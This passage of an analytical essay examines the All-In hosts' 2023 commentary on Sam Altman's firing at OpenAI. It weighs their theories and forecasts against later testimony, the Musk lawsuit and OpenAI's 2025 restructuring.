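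Palihapitiya called it a "masterstroke" that Altman had come back without a board seat, because the liability would fall on the directors. Calacanis summed this up as complete control of the business with none of the responsibility. That goes too far, since a chief executive also owes legal duties to the company. The remark was still one of the few critical things Calacanis said about Altman in the segment. He had just said "Well done, Sam," and he had some reason to be kind, since he had also just told listeners that the two were texting and that Altman would probably come on the show in the coming weeks.

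### The case for a rising share price

Near the end, Calacanis said he would have preferred a structure in which OpenAI's employees held shares and could sell some in regular secondary sales. He argued that watching the share price rise would get everyone working toward the same goal. He called this "the most perfect structure" that humans had yet created for running an organization, though he admitted it was still very imperfect. He also complained that OpenAI's board "did not have one vc on it". He and Sacks had already discussed this on X, and it extended the advice from the 20 November episode to stick with Silicon Valley's standard structure.

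The argument depends on everyone measuring success the same way. Employees with shares gain when the company becomes more valuable, and secondary sales let them turn that gain into cash before the company goes public. Investors also want the company to become more valuable. Directors who hold shares, or represent people who do, will hesitate to do something that makes the staff walk out. A venture capitalist who has watched other founders leave might also have asked the obvious questions about Microsoft, the employees and the public statement.

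Sacks added that the profit motive makes people predictable. He cited Adam Smith's observation that we rely on the self-interest of the butcher and the baker for our dinner, rather than their charity. Without the profit motive, Sacks said, people pursue political agendas instead.

A mission to benefit all of humanity is so broad that directors can use it to justify almost anything, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the directors are doing well. Equity helps with hiring. Calacanis and Madra had discussed on This Week in Startups Musk's statement that he set up xAI partly to offer recruits shares that might grow in value.

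But OpenAI's founders built the nonprofit to resist this incentive. Altman said in 2017 that they never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $86 billion can add $10 billion to its value by releasing a new model, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model causes a disaster, wiping out the company and doing $5 trillion of damage to everyone else. Shareholders can lose only what they own, so on average they gain about $9 billion from the release, while everyone else loses $50 billion. The prospect of a higher share price would therefore lead the whole company to support the wrong decision.

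Smith's example of the butcher doesn't solve this problem, because the butcher's customers can taste the meat and go elsewhere if it is bad, while the people harmed by a dangerous AI system may never have bought anything from its maker. Calacanis's structure will be more attractive to anyone who thinks such disasters are very unlikely, or that the law would make the company pay for them, but he didn't make either argument on the show.

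OpenAI also already had much of what he recommended, since its employees held stakes in the business and were about to sell some of them. Those stakes aligned the staff, as his joke about the troops acknowledged, and the staff then forced out most of the board that was supposed to put the mission first. This supports his view that a nonprofit and a profit-seeking workforce are hard to combine, but defenders of the nonprofit can cite the same events as proof of how strong the pressure was.

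Adding a venture capitalist to the board would have been harder than Calacanis suggested. One investor, Reid Hoffman, had already left the board because of conflicts of interest, and OpenAI's rules barred directors with a financial stake from the votes that mattered most here. A venture capitalist with no money in OpenAI could have voted and brought useful experience, but would have lacked the shared stake that Calacanis's argument depends on.

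### The "kill switch"

Palihapitiya brought up the board's power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI and then, as he understood it, shut off the commercial business. He was thinking of the lawsuits that would follow. Sacks took this to mean an emergency brake for AI that gets out of control. He said OpenAI had justified its complicated structure by promising a board of "wise elders" with no profit motive who could make that decision. He thought the crisis showed that this idea had completely failed. Calacanis counted eight arrows on OpenAI's organization chart and said that was too many.

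Clumsy execution doesn't prove that a design is wrong, just as one badly run company doesn't discredit shareholder control. The same structure might have produced a different result with better-prepared directors, a clear explanation and the support of senior staff. The board had also been trying to replace a chief executive rather than stop a dangerous system.

Sacks's conclusion is stronger if it rests on the board's lack of power. The directors had the legal right to fire Altman but couldn't make the decision last a week, because the employees and Microsoft opposed it. Shutting down a profitable product would have threatened the same people's money even more directly. Better directors would have helped, but they would have faced the same opposition.

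Toner and McCauley later accepted much of this. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Board Found Out About the Launch of ChatGPT on Twitter*, they said they had removed Altman to try to save the structure, and they admitted that it hadn't worked. They concluded that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, so governments need to regulate AI. That conclusion is compatible with Calacanis's, since a company with ordinary shares and a venture capitalist on its board could still answer to a regulator for harm to others. Neither he nor Sacks brought up regulation in the segment.

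## What came out later, and how Calacanis's view of Altman changed

In 2023 Calacanis and his co-hosts could only guess why the board had fired Altman. People who took part have since explained it, some of them under oath, though nearly all of them had something to gain or lose by how they told it.

### The board's reasons

OpenAI gave the first account on 8 March 2024, when it announced the findings of an investigation that its new directors had hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct. The lawyers blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and concluded that his conduct "did not mandate" removing him, according to All-In Predictions' *E155* (2025), a computer-written scorecard of the hosts' forecasts. In its announcement, OpenAI also ruled out product safety, security, the pace of development and the company's finances as reasons for his removal. Altman rejoined the board,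 and three new directors joined it. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened a whistleblower hotline.

This was less of a vindication than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't require dismissal. OpenAI had also reinstated Altman months before the lawyers reported, and it published only a summary of their report. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, later testified that the company had not told the public what really happened, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge's live coverage of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. She wasn't neutral either, since she has children with Musk and his lawyers represented her.

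Helen Toner gave her account on the TED AI Show in late May 2024. She accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes this passage and examines it claim by claim. Her best-known example, which Hetzner (2024) highlighted in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, was that the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, that he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes, and that two executives had described "psychological abuse". Toner had lost her board seat over the firing and had good reason to defend the decision.

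*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises more specific reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Microsoft had also run a test of GPT-4 in India that the committee had not cleared, and the directors did not hear about it from Altman.

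Ilya Sutskever regretted his vote within three days, but he had been considering it for at least a year. In a deposition that became public in 2025, he described a 52-page document he wrote for the board. On 11 May 2026 he told the court that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He confirmed that Altman had undermined executives and set them against one another, and said he had talked to Mira Murati about removing Altman "for a long time". A scandal could reduce the value of Sutskever's stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $7 billion, but it could also help Safe Superintelligence, the competing company he ran.

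Murati's recorded testimony supported Sutskever's account. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she was concerned about Altman telling one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person". However, Sutskever's document relied heavily on information from Murati, so the two accounts are not independent. According to Robertson and colleagues, she had wanted Altman back because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", but she also thought the directors hadn't followed a process anyone could trust.

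Toner testified by video that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Altman disputed this, saying in testimony quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He attributed some of the trouble to "misunderstandings". Satya Nadella, whose company had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, called the firing "amateur city". He said he "never got clarity" about Altman's supposed lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

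Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced sworn accounts of the 2023 firing but no ruling on Altman's honesty or on OpenAI's change of structure. Musk had accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit purpose, and he wanted $150 billion in damages for charity and an end to the for-profit structure. Doubts about Altman's honesty helped Musk's case, which is why Musk's lawyers spent so much of a trial about the nonprofit on the firing. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

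### The 2023 theories against the evidence

The explanation Calacanis first favoured, conflicts of interest, holds up best. Altman personally owned the $175 million Startup Fund, so OpenAI's investors would have received none of its profits. Altman said he didn't benefit from it either, and in April 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had ended his ownership. Calacanis had wondered on the first night whether a fund that Altman controlled might hold shares in OpenAI. The Startup Fund invested in other companies, but Calacanis was right to suspect that "no shares" might not be the whole story.

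Zilis gave another example, a deal OpenAI considered with Helion, a nuclear energy company that had no official product. Altman and Brockman were both investors in Helion at the time. She said the idea "felt super out of left field". The deal would have put Altman on both sides, which is close to what Calacanis had meant by "no conflict, no interest".

But Calacanis had treated such conflicts as normal, and Toner's complaint was that Altman hadn't told the board about his. If Altman had declared the fund at the start, the directors could have approved it or asked him to give it up. Madra's suggestion that conflicts had piled up faster than Altman disclosed them was more accurate. Neither man had guessed that Altman's own executives had complained about him. Those complaints took up much of Sutskever's evidence and had little to do with outside deals.

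By the end of the first broadcast, Calacanis thought there was a 50% chance that the "Frankenstein structure" had caused the crisis. Toner, Murati and Sutskever all described Altman's behaviour instead. A chief executive can mislead any kind of board, and an ordinary board can fire him for it. But the structure does help explain why three outside directors and the company's chief scientist could fire Altman without asking any investors.

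The security theory has gained no support. OpenAI reported that WilmerHale had ruled out security as a reason for Altman's firing. Neither Toner nor Sutskever gave a breach as a reason. The closest incident is Microsoft's test in India, which bypassed a safety committee but didn't expose anyone's data.

The Q* theory can't explain how the directors' distrust of Altman began. According to the press reports Sacks relied on, the board received a letter about Q* a few days before the firing, but Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year by then. News of a breakthrough could still have affected the timing. Sutskever had also written a 52-page document, which doesn't fit the picture of a panicked scientist that Calacanis had accepted from Sacks.

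Toner testified that the whole process started when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, so Calacanis was wrong when he guessed on the first night that Sutskever had backed Altman. Sutskever said he later signed the employees' letter to keep the company from being destroyed, which is roughly the reason Sacks had guessed for his change of sides. But Sutskever was also protecting his stake in the company, so his motives are hard to separate.

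Calacanis's forecasts were easier to check, and three of them failed:

| What Calacanis expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| All the details within 72 hours | OpenAI summarised the WilmerHale findings after 16 weeks, and Toner gave her detailed account after six months |
| $10 billion for Altman and Brockman from a sovereign wealth fund, probably by Monday | They announced no such deal, and Microsoft offered them jobs on Sunday night |
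| Altman on *All-In* "in the coming weeks" | Altman appeared on 10 May 2024, more than five months later |

Calacanis's forecast about new money was reasonable when he made it, but the opportunity for a new company closed quickly. Altman told the hosts in 2024 that by the evening of the firing he had been "feeling pretty happy" about going off to do AGI research, but some of the directors called him the next morning about coming back.

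Palihapitiya did better on 1 December, when he predicted that the secondary sale would go ahead and the valuation would hold. According to All-In Predictions, OpenAI's employees sold shares in February 2024 at a valuation of $86 billion, in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. The "destruction of equity value" that had dominated the 20 November episode therefore lasted a few months at most. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion. These events don't show whether Calacanis was right on the first night that the company could manage without Altman for a while, because it never had to.

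### An ordinary company, almost

On 1 December 2023 Calacanis asked whether Altman would now make OpenAI an ordinary business, give the nonprofit some equity and "clean up the original sin". The recapitalisation of October 2025 gave the nonprofit equity and went part of the way towards making OpenAI an ordinary business. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new public benefit corporation, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

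Calacanis's question implied that the nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares. OpenAI's management had wanted to move in that direction but changed the plan under pressure from regulators and others. OpenAI kept the arrangement Calacanis disliked most, a nonprofit in charge of a profit-seeking company. The foundation still appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time. Its safety and security committee can also order the company to halt the release of a model, under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

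The nonprofit gave up more financially. Under the 2019 rules, it would have received everything above the investors' caps, so most of the profits from an enormous success would have gone to charity. It now has a fixed block of shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Returns for investors and employees are no longer capped, which is close to the incentive Calacanis had recommended.

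Sacks had expected Altman to get control of the nonprofit. Altman sits on the foundation's board, but the other directors, Microsoft and the state authorities can all restrain him. The foundation has considerable legal powers, but so did the old board, and investors and employees now have far more money at stake than in 2023.

### The May 2024 interview

When Altman finally came on *All-In*, Palihapitiya brought up the firing, and Calacanis then asked a string of questions, including "Did you find AGI?" Sacks asked whether directors from the nonprofit world had clashed with those who knew startups. Altman pointed out that all of them were directors of a nonprofit. He disagreed strongly with what the old board had done, but he spoke of its members more kindly than Calacanis and Sacks had in December, saying he had "never once doubted their integrity" or their commitment to safe AGI.

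Calacanis went back to his theory from the first night. He told Altman, "You are a great deal maker," and listed the projects people were talking about: a device with Jony Ive, the investment in Humane, and a chip venture for which Altman was supposedly raising $7 trillion. He asked whether "this group of nonprofit people didn't trust you" because the directors couldn't tell which opportunities belonged to OpenAI and which to Altman.

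It was the right question, but Altman never said whether the board had trusted him. He said that device or chip companies would be OpenAI projects and that OpenAI would get the equity. He said he wished he had taken shares himself, because it would have saved him from conspiracy theories. Calacanis then asked where the $7 trillion figure had come from. He didn't mention the Startup Fund, although Reuters had reported the change in its ownership the month before.

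In the recap after Altman left, Calacanis presented the answer as "breaking news", saying that all those projects were part of OpenAI and that this was "something people didn't know before". That went further than Altman had, since Humane was a separate company in which Altman had invested, and he had spoken of the chip venture as something OpenAI might do. Sacks, who had offered a detailed story about Q* and chips in December, was more careful this time. He thought there had been "some sort of culture clash" on the board and added that "we don't really know more than that".

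The conversation was friendly throughout. Calacanis reminisced about a poker hand, and Altman said he would love to play again, which suggests they knew each other better than Calacanis's "not besties" had implied. Palihapitiya congratulated Altman and predicted that OpenAI would be one of the four companies that mattered in AI. Calacanis explained that the hosts didn't ask about Musk's lawsuit because Altman wouldn't have been able to comment. A little later he announced that Musk would speak at the All-In Summit for the third time. Musk was now suing Altman, and Calacanis had reasons to stay on good terms with both men.

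### Harsher words, and silence about the board

Eleven days later, on 21 May 2024, Calacanis discussed OpenAI again on his own podcast, This Week in Startups, in the episode *OpenAI drama, billion-dollar exits, and founder salaries with new co-host Alex Wilhelm* (2024). In its exit agreements, OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they disparaged the company. Calacanis and Wilhelm discussed whether the threat could silence people who worked on safety, though they noted that companies rarely carry out such threats.

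They then turned to Scarlett Johansson, who had refused to voice ChatGPT and was angry when OpenAI released a voice that sounded like hers. Recall's summary of the episode (2024) mentions concern about a "lack of respect for content" in the industry, but it doesn't identify the speaker, so it doesn't show that Calacanis had turned against Altman. Still, both disputes were about consent and candour, the issues Toner would raise about Altman a week later.

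An episode from December 2024 calls Altman a "supervillain". The word suggests that the mood had changed in the year since Calacanis's "Well done, Sam". But without a transcript, it's impossible to tell whether he chose the word himself or meant it as a joke.

Around the end of October 2025, *All-In* interviewed Musk in an episode with "OpenAI Betrayal" in its title. The chapter list on LanguaTalk includes the lawsuit, the for-profit conversion and "how much Elon should own". Sacks had already argued in November 2023 that Musk deserved shares for his early donations. The title reflects Musk's side of the dispute, but it is weak evidence of what each host thinks, especially since Musk was the guest and is the one suing.

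The hosts returned to the case on 1 May 2026, in the first week of the trial. They discussed OpenAI's prospects of going public and how the suit might affect charitable trust law, according to Shortform's *OpenAI Misses Targets, Codex vs Claude, Elon vs Sam Trial* (2026). Murati, Toner and Sutskever had not yet testified.

Calacanis is not known to have withdrawn his criticism of the 2023 board. He called it unprofessional in December 2023, and his description of it in May 2024 as "this group of nonprofit people" was not much kinder. He is also not known to have commented on Toner's interview or testimony. His interview with Altman, the clearest record of his later thinking, took place before she explained herself.

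Calacanis could think less of Altman and keep the same opinion of the directors. Murati similarly described Altman as deceptive but still faulted the way the board removed him. But if Calacanis came to distrust Altman, he would have to concede that the directors had noticed the problem before he did.
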